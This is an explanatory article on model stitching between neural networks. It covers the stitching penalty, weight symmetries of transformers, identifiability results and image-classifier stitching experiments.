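# Why stitching layers between models works only sometimes, and what that reveals

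## What it means to stitch two networks together

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks by building a third from their parts. The lower layers of one network, the sender, process an input. A small trained map translates the result, and the upper layers of the other network, the receiver, finish the computation. If this hybrid performs about as well as the receiver alone, the two networks are compatible at that point, at least for that task. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method for image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to language models. The terms sender and receiver follow *Model Stitching* (2023).

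### Layers, activations and training

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given input are its activations, and researchers also call the whole list the layer's representation of that input. Each number belongs to one unit. In the standard design, which Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, explain for beginners, unit $i$ multiplies each incoming activation $a_j$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, sums the products, adds a fixed number $b_i$ (the bias) and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

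$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

With incoming activations of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.3, the total is 0.3 and the unit outputs 0.3. If both incoming activations are 1, the total is −0.2, which the nonlinear step turns into an output of 0. Without that step, any number of layers would collapse into a single affine map (multiplication by a matrix followed by adding a fixed vector).

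Training chooses the weights and biases to lower the loss, a single number that measures the network's mistakes. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over examples. If that probability is 0.9, the loss for that example is 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A random seed fixes the starting weights, and usually the order of the training examples as well, so two runs on the same data with different seeds end at different weights. The two networks may well score the same, but they may still work differently inside, because similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity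 of Neural Network Models*.

Most current language models are transformers, and for these the place to cut is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the design in these terms. The model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. Every layer then has two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back:

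$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

The running vector $h$ is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token, and these scores determine the probabilities. The lower layers pass information to the upper ones only through this stream, so if we cut the network between two layers, a single map applied at every position of the text can translate everything the upper layers receive.

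### The stitched model and its penalty

Take a sender $A$ and a receiver $B$. Cut $A$ after layer $i$ and $B$ after layer $j$, and freeze the weights of both. Write $A_{\le i}$ for the part of $A$ below its cut, $B_{>j}$ for the part of $B$ above its cut, and $T$ for the map between them, the stitching layer. The stitched model is

$$S(x) = B_{>j}\big(T(A_{\le i}(x))\big), \qquad T(a) = Ma + c$$

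The second formula is the usual affine choice for $T$. The matrix $M$ has one column for each of the sender's activations at the cut and one row for each of the receiver's, so the two networks can differ in width. Training adjusts only $M$ and $c$. In image networks, the same small matrix is applied at every location in the image, much as one map is applied at every position in a text.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) state the question behind this construction as "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?" They distinguish two ways of finding $T$. Direct matching runs both networks on the same inputs and fits $T$ so that its output is close to the receiver's own activations. Task-loss matching trains $T$ so that the stitched model does well on the task, without using those activations.

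The usual yardstick is the stitching penalty, which Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define as the loss or error of the best stitched model minus that of the unmodified receiver:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{T}\ \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>j}\circ T\circ A_{\le i}\big) - \mathcal{L}(B)$$

The circles mean that each part feeds the next, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss or the error rate on test data. In an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, the receiver was the image classifier AlexNet, which misclassified 43% of test images on its own. They replaced its lower layers with those of another network trained on the same image collection and joined the two parts with a trained stitch. With the stitch after the first convolutional layer, the error was still 43%, a penalty of zero. With the stitch after the fifth, the error was 50%, a penalty of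 7 percentage points. When the parts were joined directly, without a stitch, the error exceeded 99%, a penalty of more than 56 points.

The penalty can also be negative. If the receiver alone errs on 10% of inputs and the stitched model errs on 8%, the penalty is −2 points, and the sender's lower layers work better for the receiver than its own did. Swapping the roles of the two networks generally gives a different number, so the penalty is not a symmetric distance between them. The formula takes the minimum over more maps than anyone can try, so researchers report the penalty of the best map their training found. A high penalty can mean either that no good map exists or that training didn't find one.

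Two quite different representations can still produce a low stitching penalty. Bansal and colleagues give the example of appending 1,000 random numbers to a representation. The longer list differs a good deal from the original, but a stitch can give the added numbers zero weight, which leaves the penalty unchanged. Stitching detects only the differences that matter to the receiving network on the chosen task. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage over measures of geometric similarity, and for their purposes it probably is.

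### Between no map and full retraining

Stitching uses a trained map because plugging the sender's activations straight into the receiver would be too strict a test. Which unit carries which piece of information depends on the random seed, so even two networks that are identical except for the order of their units would fail it. In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment, two networks had an error above 99% when connected directly, but proved largely compatible with a trained map between them.

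At the other end, one could keep the sender's lower layers and retrain everything above the cut. Bansal and colleagues tried this on a deep image network whose lower layers were frozen at their random starting weights. The retrained upper layers compensated for so much that the test could fail to distinguish trained lower layers from random ones, which means that passing it reveals little about the sender.

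An affine stitch sits between these two. It can reorder activations, mix them in fixed proportions, drop the useless ones, and rotate and stretch the activation space, but it cannot compute a new nonlinear feature. Suppose the sender's activations record separately whether an image contains a wheel and whether it contains a wing (1 for yes, 0 for no), while the receiver's upper layers depend on an activation that is 1 when exactly one of the two is present. No affine map can produce that activation from the sender's two. If the receiver's frozen layers cannot compensate for the missing activation, the penalty will be larger.

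As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of a randomly initialised network to a trained receiver. The penalty was high, especially when the cut was far up the network, but low for cuts after the first few layers. So a successful stitch near the input is weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing there, since those layers may not have needed to learn much.

Researchers must choose how flexible to make the stitch, and that choice determines which differences count as superficial. If the stitch can only reorder units, only differences in their order count. Allowing rotation adds differences in the choice of axes, and allowing any affine map adds stretching and shifting. Affine maps are the usual choice. They are small compared with a network, but between two layers of 512 units, $M$ and $c$ together still contain 262,656 adjustable numbers.

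### Transplanting a block from the middle

Everything so far involves a single cut, with one network below it and the other above. A different operation takes a stretch of layers out of the middle of $A$ and sets it into $B$. Now $B$ supplies both the bottom and the top, and the signal has to cross between the two networks twice:

$$x \;\to\; B_{\le j} \;\to\; T_{\text{in}} \;\to\; A_{i+1,\dots,k} \;\to\; T_{\text{out}} \;\to\; B_{>m}$$

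The first map turns $B$'s activations into inputs that suit $A$'s block, and the second turns the block's output back into something that $B$'s upper layers can use. This is a harder test than the one-cut version because the block works on inputs that are already approximate, and the second map adds its own errors to the output. Bansal and colleagues tested only the one-cut version, but noted that stitching could also plug in intermediate layers and assemble a new model from a collection of trained parts. *Deep Model Reassembly*, a 2022 method described in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026), divides pretrained models into blocks and selects among them to build a new network.

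Differences in width hurt more with two maps. If $B$'s residual stream is 768 numbers wide and $A$'s is 512, the map in compresses 768 numbers to 512, and the map out can then reach only a 512-dimensional slice of $B$'s stream. The part of the stream outside that slice no longer varies with the input when it reaches $B$'s upper layers. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) met this limit in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, when they used a pair of affine maps, one up and one down, to carry an interpretability tool from a small language model to a larger one. The tool could then detect and write features only within a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's stream. Because transformer layers add to the stream, a transplanted block can partly avoid this limit if $B$'s own stream stays in place and only what the block would have added is carried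 across.

### Two extreme pictures

Lenc and Vedaldi observed that a network retrained on the same data can end up with different weights, and asked whether such differences are "genuine or just apparent". Bansal and colleagues later described two extreme answers to this question.

In the "snowflakes" view, even networks with the same architecture and data solve the task differently inside whenever their seeds differ, so their parts do not fit together. In the "Anna Karenina" view, named after Tolstoy's opening line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, whatever their seed, architecture or training objective.

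The two views predict different penalties. If successful networks are alike inside, the penalty for a simple stitch should be small at any depth, and the lower layers of a better network (one that is larger or trained on more data, for example) should improve a weaker receiver. If every network is different inside, the penalty should be large everywhere except perhaps near the input, where even random layers work. There are also intermediate possibilities, such as networks being similar in their lower layers but not higher up, or similar only when they share training data.

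A broader debate about universality concerns the same contrast. Its best-known position is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it, the hypothesis holds that networks' representations grow more alike with scale, even between models of images and models of text, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that, if this is right, every remaining difference between representations would have to be idiosyncratic noise. Chen and colleagues think the strongest form of universality is unlikely for language models and build on a weaker form, in which models share many but not all features.

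### Why the answer matters for interpretability and safety training

Stitching is of interest partly because training new image models is expensive. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers should keep training new models or put more effort into combining the ones they have. Combining models is realistic only if their parts are compatible.

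The question also matters for interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers usually build interpretability tools for one model at a time, as Mukherjee (2026) observes in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. Two typical tools are the probe, a direction in the activations used to read off a concept such as whether a statement is true, and the steering vector, a direction added to the activations to change behaviour, for instance to make a model refuse a request. Finding these directions takes labelled data and work inside the particular model. If an affine map links two models' residual streams, it can carry such directions from one to the other. Otherwise, researchers have to find them again for every new model.

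Safety training raises the same question with more at stake. A safety fine-tune further trains a pretrained model, called the base model, to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The resulting weight changes are fitted to the base model's internal coordinates, so moving them to another model requires some correspondence between the two models. A stitch is one way to look for it.

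A low stitching penalty would be encouraging here, but it is an average over the test inputs, and safety training matters most on inputs that may be rare. If one test prompt in a thousand is a harmful request, a stitched model could mishandle every harmful request and still have a penalty of only 0.1 percentage points, provided it matches the receiver's accuracy on the other prompts.

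## Why two networks that compute the same function can have incompatible layers

Networks with only two hidden units are enough to show how a mere difference in the order of the units defeats a direct connection.

### A toy example

Network $A$ takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and its output weights are $(1, -1)$, so it outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Network $B$ has the same hidden units in the opposite order, with output weights $(-1, 1)$, so it computes the same function. On the input $(3, 1)$, $A$ has hidden activations $(3, 1)$ and outputs $3 - 1 = 2$, while $B$ has hidden activations $(1, 3)$ and outputs $-1 + 3 = 2$.

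If we feed $A$'s hidden activations straight into $B$'s output weights, we get $-3 + 1 = -2$. This hybrid has the wrong sign on every input where the correct answer isn't zero. A stitch that swaps the two activations repairs it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix},\qquad (-1)\cdot 1+1\cdot 3=2$$

Like the transplant, averaging the two networks' weights fails because their hidden units are in different orders. The first hidden unit has incoming weights $(1, 0)$ in $A$ and $(0, 1)$ in $B$, which average to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the second unit's weights average to the same pair. The output weights average to $(0, 0)$, so the averaged network outputs 0 on every input. If we reorder $B$'s units to match $A$'s before averaging, the two sets of weights are identical and their average is $A$.

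### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Swapping units is a symmetry, a change to a network's weights that leaves the function it computes unchanged. Larger networks have many more symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts those of transformers into classes, from reorderings up to arbitrary invertible matrices. The class depends mostly on the nonlinear step that the change has to pass through.

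Take a feed-forward block with $n$ hidden units and a nonlinear function $\phi$ that acts on each unit separately:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$$

Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries of a vector. The permutation symmetry replaces the weights by

$$W_1' = PW_1,\qquad b_1' = Pb_1,\qquad W_2' = W_2P^\top$$

Because $\phi$ applies the same function to each unit, $\phi(Pz) = P\phi(z)$, and the $P^\top$ in the second layer cancels the $P$. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ such orderings, which is 3,628,800 for 10 units and a 1,167-digit number for 512.

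Some nonlinear functions allow more changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$. With $c = 10$ for the first unit of the toy network, the hidden activations on $(3, 1)$ become $(30, 1)$, the output weights become $(0.1, -1)$, and the output is still 2. A negative $c$ does not work, since ReLU turns negative totals into zero. We can also split a ReLU unit into two, one with a fraction $\alpha$ of the incoming weights and bias and one with the remaining $1-\alpha$, to get a wider network that computes the same function. Neither change preserves the function with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers.

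Other transformers use a gated feed-forward block, which multiplies two sets of hidden activations together, unit by unit:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

Only the gate branch passes through $\phi$. Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that one can therefore scale each unit of the other branch by any nonzero number and undo the scaling in $W_{\text{down}}$. Rotating the hidden units is not a symmetry, because a rotation mixes units and $\phi$ acts on each separately.

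### Symmetries of attention

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a position $m$ with input $x_m$, each head computes a query $W_Qx_m$ and compares it with the key $W_Kx_n$ of every position $n$ that it may look at. The comparison yields a score, and the scores determine weights $\alpha_{mn}$ that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values $W_Vx_n$ and sends it to the residual stream through an output matrix:

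$$\text{score}_{mn} = \frac{(W_Qx_m)^\top(W_Kx_n)}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad \text{head}_m = W_O\sum_n\alpha_{mn}W_Vx_n$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head. The block adds up the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads makes no difference. A block with 12 heads has 479,001,600 equivalent orderings.

Inside a head there is more freedom, because nothing nonlinear stands between the query and key matrices, or between the value and output matrices. For any invertible matrices $C$ and $D$ of size $d_h \times d_h$, the replacements

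$$W_Q' = CW_Q,\quad W_K' = C^{-\top}W_K,\qquad W_V' = DW_V,\quad W_O' = W_OD^{-1}$$

leave every score and every output unchanged ($C^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $C$). In the score, $C^\top$ meets $C^{-\top}$ and the two cancel. In the output, $D^{-1}$ cancels $D$.

Position encodings can take away part of this freedom. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs some signal of where each token stands. The original design added a fixed pattern to the input, which leaves the symmetries as they were. Most current language models instead use rotary position encodings, which group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on

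$$(W_Qx_m)^\top R_{n-m}(W_Kx_n)$$

where the rotation $R_{n-m}$ depends only on the distance between the two tokens. It now stands between $C^\top$ and $C^{-\top}$, which cancel only if $C^\top$ commutes with $R_{n-m}$ for every distance. That restricts $C$ to separate $2\times2$ blocks of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&-b\\b&a\end{pmatrix}$$

Each of these rotates one pair of coordinates and scales it. Reflections are excluded because they do not commute with rotations, as *FPTQuant* (2025) notes. Different pairs cannot mix because they turn at different speeds. For a head of width 128, the number of free entries in $C$ falls from 16,384 to 128. According to *WUSH-KV* (2026), even fewer changes are allowed if a model also normalises its queries and keys with a learned factor for each coordinate. Both papers are about compressing language models, where engineers use these symmetries to make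 the numbers easier to round.

The rotary encoding does not act on the values, so $D$ can still be any invertible matrix. In many models, though, several heads share one set of keys and values. Those heads must then share the same change, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out for rotations.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proved that this list is complete for a single attention layer with rotary encodings, assuming that all the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads of a layer compute the same scores. Suppose two such layers compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer that contains both sets of heads and always outputs zero. Heads with different scoring rules cannot cancel each other out, so every head in one layer must match a head in the other. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list for a deep network.

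### One rotation for the whole residual stream

The last symmetry acts on the residual stream. Before a block reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. In the version called RMSNorm, this step divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i h_i^2}},\qquad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_{\ell-1})\big)$$

$F_\ell$ is the computation of one block, and $d$ is the width of the stream. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the normalisation passes a rotation through untouched, and it removes any overall scaling. Let $G$ be a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and $g$ a positive number. If the whole stream changes from $h$ to $gGh$, every matrix that reads from the stream can absorb the change, and so can every matrix that writes to it:

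$$W_{\text{read}}' = W_{\text{read}}\,G^\top,\qquad W_{\text{write}}' = gG\,W_{\text{write}}$$

The matrix that turns tokens into vectors counts as a writer, and the one that produces the final scores counts as a reader. Real RMSNorm layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which would interfere with a rotation, but one can first move those factors into the next matrix. The older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, can be rewritten as RMSNorm in a similar way. Stretching some directions more than others is not a symmetry, because it changes the relative lengths of vectors, which affects the normalisation.

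All layers have to share the same $G$ because each block adds its output to the stream. Suppose the stream holds $(1, 0)$ and a block adds $(0, 1)$, which gives $(1, 1)$. After a quarter turn, the stream holds $(0, 1)$ and the block should add $(-1, 0)$. The sum is $(-1, 1)$, which is $(1, 1)$ after a quarter turn. If the block kept its old coordinates, it would add $(0, 1)$ instead, and the stream would hold $(0, 2)$, which has the wrong length. Each feed-forward block can, however, have its own ordering of hidden units, because the ordering doesn't carry over to the next block.

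### What one affine stitch can undo

A stitch only has to correct for symmetries that change the activations at the point where the two models are joined. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of the query-key change, which transforms a head's queries and keys but leaves the residual stream unchanged. A stitch in the residual stream therefore doesn't have to correct for it.

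| Symmetry | Activations it changes | What a stitch there has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units | Hidden layer of one feed-forward block | Reorder |
| Scale of hidden units | Hidden layer of one feed-forward block | Multiply each activation by a constant |
| Order of heads | The separate heads of one attention block | Reorder whole heads |
| Query-key change | Queries and keys of one head | Apply an invertible matrix |
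| Value-output change | Values of one head | Apply an invertible matrix |
| Rotation and scale of the stream | Residual stream at every depth | Rotate and rescale |

An affine map can perform every operation in the last column. For the usual cut, between two layers of a transformer, only the bottom row matters, because the other changes cancel within the blocks where they occur. So if two transformers differ only by these symmetries, an affine stitch can join them with zero penalty, and the same stitch works at every depth because the rotation is shared. A block from the middle of one would also fit into the other, with the rotation applied to its input and the inverse applied to its output.

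Averaging weights is much more demanding than stitching because it requires undoing every symmetry in the table in every layer at once, so two networks that are easy to stitch may still average badly. Researchers have therefore developed algorithms that search for these symmetries.

### The same function in a different order of steps

Exact symmetries are not the only way for two networks to compute the same function. In the earlier example of the wheel and the wing, a network had to output 1 if exactly one of the two was present. Write $u$ and $v$ for the two inputs, each 0 or 1, and consider two networks with two hidden layers each:

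- The early network computes $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)$ and $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$ in its first hidden layer. In its second, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2t)$, which is already the answer.
- The late network copies $u$ and $v$ in its first hidden layer, computes $s$ and $t$ in its second, and outputs $s-2t$.

Both are right on all four inputs. If we cut both after the first hidden layer, a stitch from the early network to the late one can pass $s$ in place of $u$ and 0 in place of $v$, and the late network's upper layers then produce the right answer every time. No affine stitch works in the other direction, because the early network has only one ReLU left above the cut, and a ReLU of an affine function of $u$ and $v$ can be right on at most three of the four inputs. This stitch fails even though the networks have identical outputs, because the early network has already done a nonlinear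 step that the late network has yet to do. Cutting the late network one layer further up would have worked.

### When equal outputs imply matching representations

For the last representation before the output, theory does offer a guarantee. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that give each possible output $y$ (a class, or the next token) a probability of the form

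$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the final representation of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector that belongs to the output $y$. Standard language models have this form, as do many classifiers. The theorem of linear identifiability states that if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final representations differ only by an invertible matrix.

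The proof is short. Take two outputs and divide their probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is $(g(y_1)-g(y_2))^\top f(x)$. The second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same ratio, so the two expressions are equal. If the representation has $d$ dimensions, choose $d$ pairs of outputs and put the differences $g(y_1)-g(y_2)$ into the columns of a matrix $L$, and likewise $L'$ for the second model. Then

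$$L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x)$$

The last step works only if both matrices are invertible. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least $d+1$ possible outputs. GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens, has far more outputs than dimensions. A ten-class image classifier with a 512-dimensional final representation does not meet the condition.

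The theorem allows the two models to have different architectures, but their final representations must have the same width and their output probabilities must be exactly equal, which two separate training runs practically never produce. It also does not cover intermediate layers, where most stitching takes place. The early and late networks show that no such theorem can hold for those layers without a further assumption.

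### When outputs are only close

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have dissimilar representations even when their output probabilities are close by the most common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, weighted by the first model's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio between the first model's probability and the second's. Outputs that are very unlikely under the first model therefore add little to it. If the first model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the second gives it one in a billion, that token contributes only about 0.000007.

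Their construction uses this. The inputs form clusters, one around the vector $g(y)$ of each output. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, so different clusters are neighbours. As the vectors $g(y)$ get longer, both models assign more probability to the same outputs, and their remaining differences are in outputs with tiny probabilities. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, stayed at or below 0.001.

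Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional final representation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Two runs had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one and between automobiles and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between the runs was 0.55. I would not read too much into this pair, because two dimensions leave little room for ten classes, and the KL divergence between the runs was 1.1, which is not small. It does show that networks with nearly the same test loss can still have different representations.

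Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models have similar representations if they are close enough under a stricter distance, which is based on log-probabilities and counts unlikely outputs fully. If the models are within $\epsilon$ of each other, the dissimilarity between their $d$-dimensional representations is at most $2d\epsilon$. Dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2d)$. For the two-dimensional classifiers, this threshold is 0.25, but the actual distance was about 1.55. For a 768-dimensional representation, the threshold is about 0.00065.

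In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), they used a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits, which are the scores before conversion to probabilities. A small logit distance again implies a nearly linear relation between the final representations, as long as the logits vary in as many independent directions as the representation has dimensions. They also worked out when a small KL divergence is sufficient after all. If neither model ever gives any output a probability below $\tau$, with $\tau$ less than 1/3, then

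$$(\text{logit distance})^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\times\text{KL divergence}$$

With 50,000 possible tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. This matters for distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues found that linear probes recovered human-interpretable concepts less well from students trained to minimise the KL divergence than from students trained to match the logits.

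### A bound on the stitching error

These results start from the outputs and draw conclusions about the final representation. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, go in the other direction, from similar representations to a successful stitch, and their result applies at any layer. They measure the similarity of representations by kernel alignment. For each network, make a table $K$ with one entry for every pair of inputs, the inner product of their activations. The alignment is the cosine between the two tables:

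$$\frac{\langle K_1,K_2\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle K_1,K_1\rangle\,\langle K_2,K_2\rangle}}$$

It is high when the two networks consider the same pairs of inputs similar. The bound itself uses a close relative of this score. Let $\Delta$ be the mean squared error that remains when the best linear map predicts the receiver's activations from the sender's, in other words the error of direct matching at its best. Let $R$ be the receiver's own mean squared error on the task. Finally, let $\kappa$ be a limit on how strongly the receiver's upper layers can amplify a change: if their input moves by some distance, their output moves by at most $\kappa$ times that distance. The best linear stitch then has an error $R_{\text{stitch}}$ with

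$$R_{\text{stitch}} \;\le\; R + \kappa^2\Delta + 2\kappa\sqrt{\Delta R},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sqrt{R_{\text{stitch}}}\;\le\;\sqrt{R}+\kappa\sqrt{\Delta}$$

The second form shows where the bound comes from. The stitch's output differs from the receiver's activations by a root-mean-square distance of $\sqrt\Delta$. The upper layers amplify this difference by at most $\kappa$, and the result adds to the receiver's own error. If $R = 0.04$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the stitched error is at most $(0.2+0.1)^2 = 0.09$ when $\kappa = 1$. When $\kappa = 10$, the limit is $(0.2+1)^2 = 1.44$, which is 36 times the receiver's own error.

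The theorem's main weakness is its dependence on $\kappa$. The simplest way to bound $\kappa$ for a stack of layers is to multiply the limits of the individual layers, and in a deep network that product can be enormous. The theorem also assumes squared error, whereas classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy. It guarantees that a good stitch exists, but not that training will find it.

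The bound also works in only one direction. Close alignment implies that a good stitch exists, but Insulla and colleagues note that a good stitch can exist without close alignment. The upper layers may ignore most of the stitch's errors, much as they could ignore the 1,000 random numbers in Bansal and colleagues' example.

The gap between the two is widest at a cut just before a linear output layer. There the stitch and the receiver's output matrix multiply into a single matrix, and Insulla and colleagues show that the stitched error equals the lowest error any linear output layer could achieve on the sender's representation. Training the stitch is then equivalent to training a new output layer for the sender, so we learn nothing about the receiver. This holds only if the receiver's output matrix can produce every combination of outputs, which requires at least as many activations as outputs.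 The ten-class classifier with 512 activations can meet that requirement, but a language model with more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions cannot, so a stitch at its last layer does test whether the two representations match.

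## Experiments that train a stitch between two networks

Symmetries explain why two networks need a stitch, but no theorem guarantees that separate training runs differ only by symmetries or that one affine map can connect their middle layers. Researchers had to test both possibilities experimentally, starting with image classifiers.

### Exchanging the lower layers of AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every location in the image, followed by three ordinary ones. In their original experiments, Lenc and Vedaldi used as the receiver an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They took the lower layers from three other networks of nearly the same design, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs) and one on a mixture of both. They trained a stitch after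 each convolutional layer, using task-loss matching on ImageNet, and measured the stitched model's error. AlexNet's own error was 43%.

| Cut after convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

With the stitch after the first layer, the sender's training data made no difference. After the fifth, error rose by 22 percentage points with the sender trained only on scenes and by 7 with the one trained on ImageNet. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic image codes and that the fifth is more specific to the task. The networks still had much in common at the fifth layer, since random guessing among 1,000 classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

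Some of the penalty probably came from imperfect training of the stitch. In a 2018 extended version of the paper, Lenc and Vedaldi also stitched layers of a network to themselves. The perfect stitch in this case is the identity map, but training started from a random map and did not quite reach it, so the error rose modestly.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

Csiszárik and colleagues removed the differences in data and task. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same images and varied only the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two of their architectures, Tiny-10 and ResNet-20, classified CIFAR-10 images. The third, Inception V1, predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of the faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. (A ResNet, or residual network, consists of blocks that add their output to their input, much like the blocks of a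 transformer.)

For direct matching, they fitted the stitch by least squares:

$$\min_{M,\,c}\ \sum_n \lVert Ma_n + c - b_n\rVert^2$$

Here $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the sender's and the receiver's activations at the same location of the same image. The solution has a closed formula, so this method needs no gradual training. Task-loss matching started from the least-squares solution and then trained the stitch for 30 passes through the data, with the receiver's output probabilities as the target. The main findings were the same when the true labels were the target.

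Task-loss matching brought the stitched ResNet-20 close to the receiver's accuracy at nearly every layer. Direct matching did fairly well at almost every layer of Tiny-10 and at several layers of ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at ResNet-20's other layers. As the task loss fell during training, the stitch's output moved away from the receiver's own activations. Some movement was inevitable because training started from the least-squares fit, which is the closest possible, but the movement also improved performance. The least-squares fit treats errors of the same size alike, while the receiver's upper layers are much more sensitive to some of those errors than to others.

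The worst result came from cutting ResNet-20 after its first convolutional layer, where the stitched model reached only 80% of the receiver's accuracy. This was unexpected because early layers were easy to stitch in Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment. ResNet-20's first layer has only 16 channels (activations per image location), which may be part of the reason, since Csiszárik and colleagues found that stitches worked better as they made the network two, three and four times as wide.

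Where the stitch's training started also mattered. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitches for Tiny-10 from 50 random starting points and 50 least-squares ones. Most ended at similar accuracy, but training sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. The least-squares start was consistently good. In *Stitchable Neural Networks*, Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023) used stitches to assemble image models of many sizes from a few pretrained ones. They also found the least-squares solution unreliable by itself but useful as a starting point.

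On CelebA, task-loss stitches between networks trained from two seeds retained at least 99.8% of the receiver's accuracy at every cut. With a sender trained on ImageNet instead, the figure fell from 99.8% at the lowest cut to 97.0% at the highest. For most CelebA attributes, one answer is much more common than the other, and always giving the more common answer already achieves 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy. At the highest cut, the stitched network therefore lost about a quarter of the receiver's improvement over that baseline.

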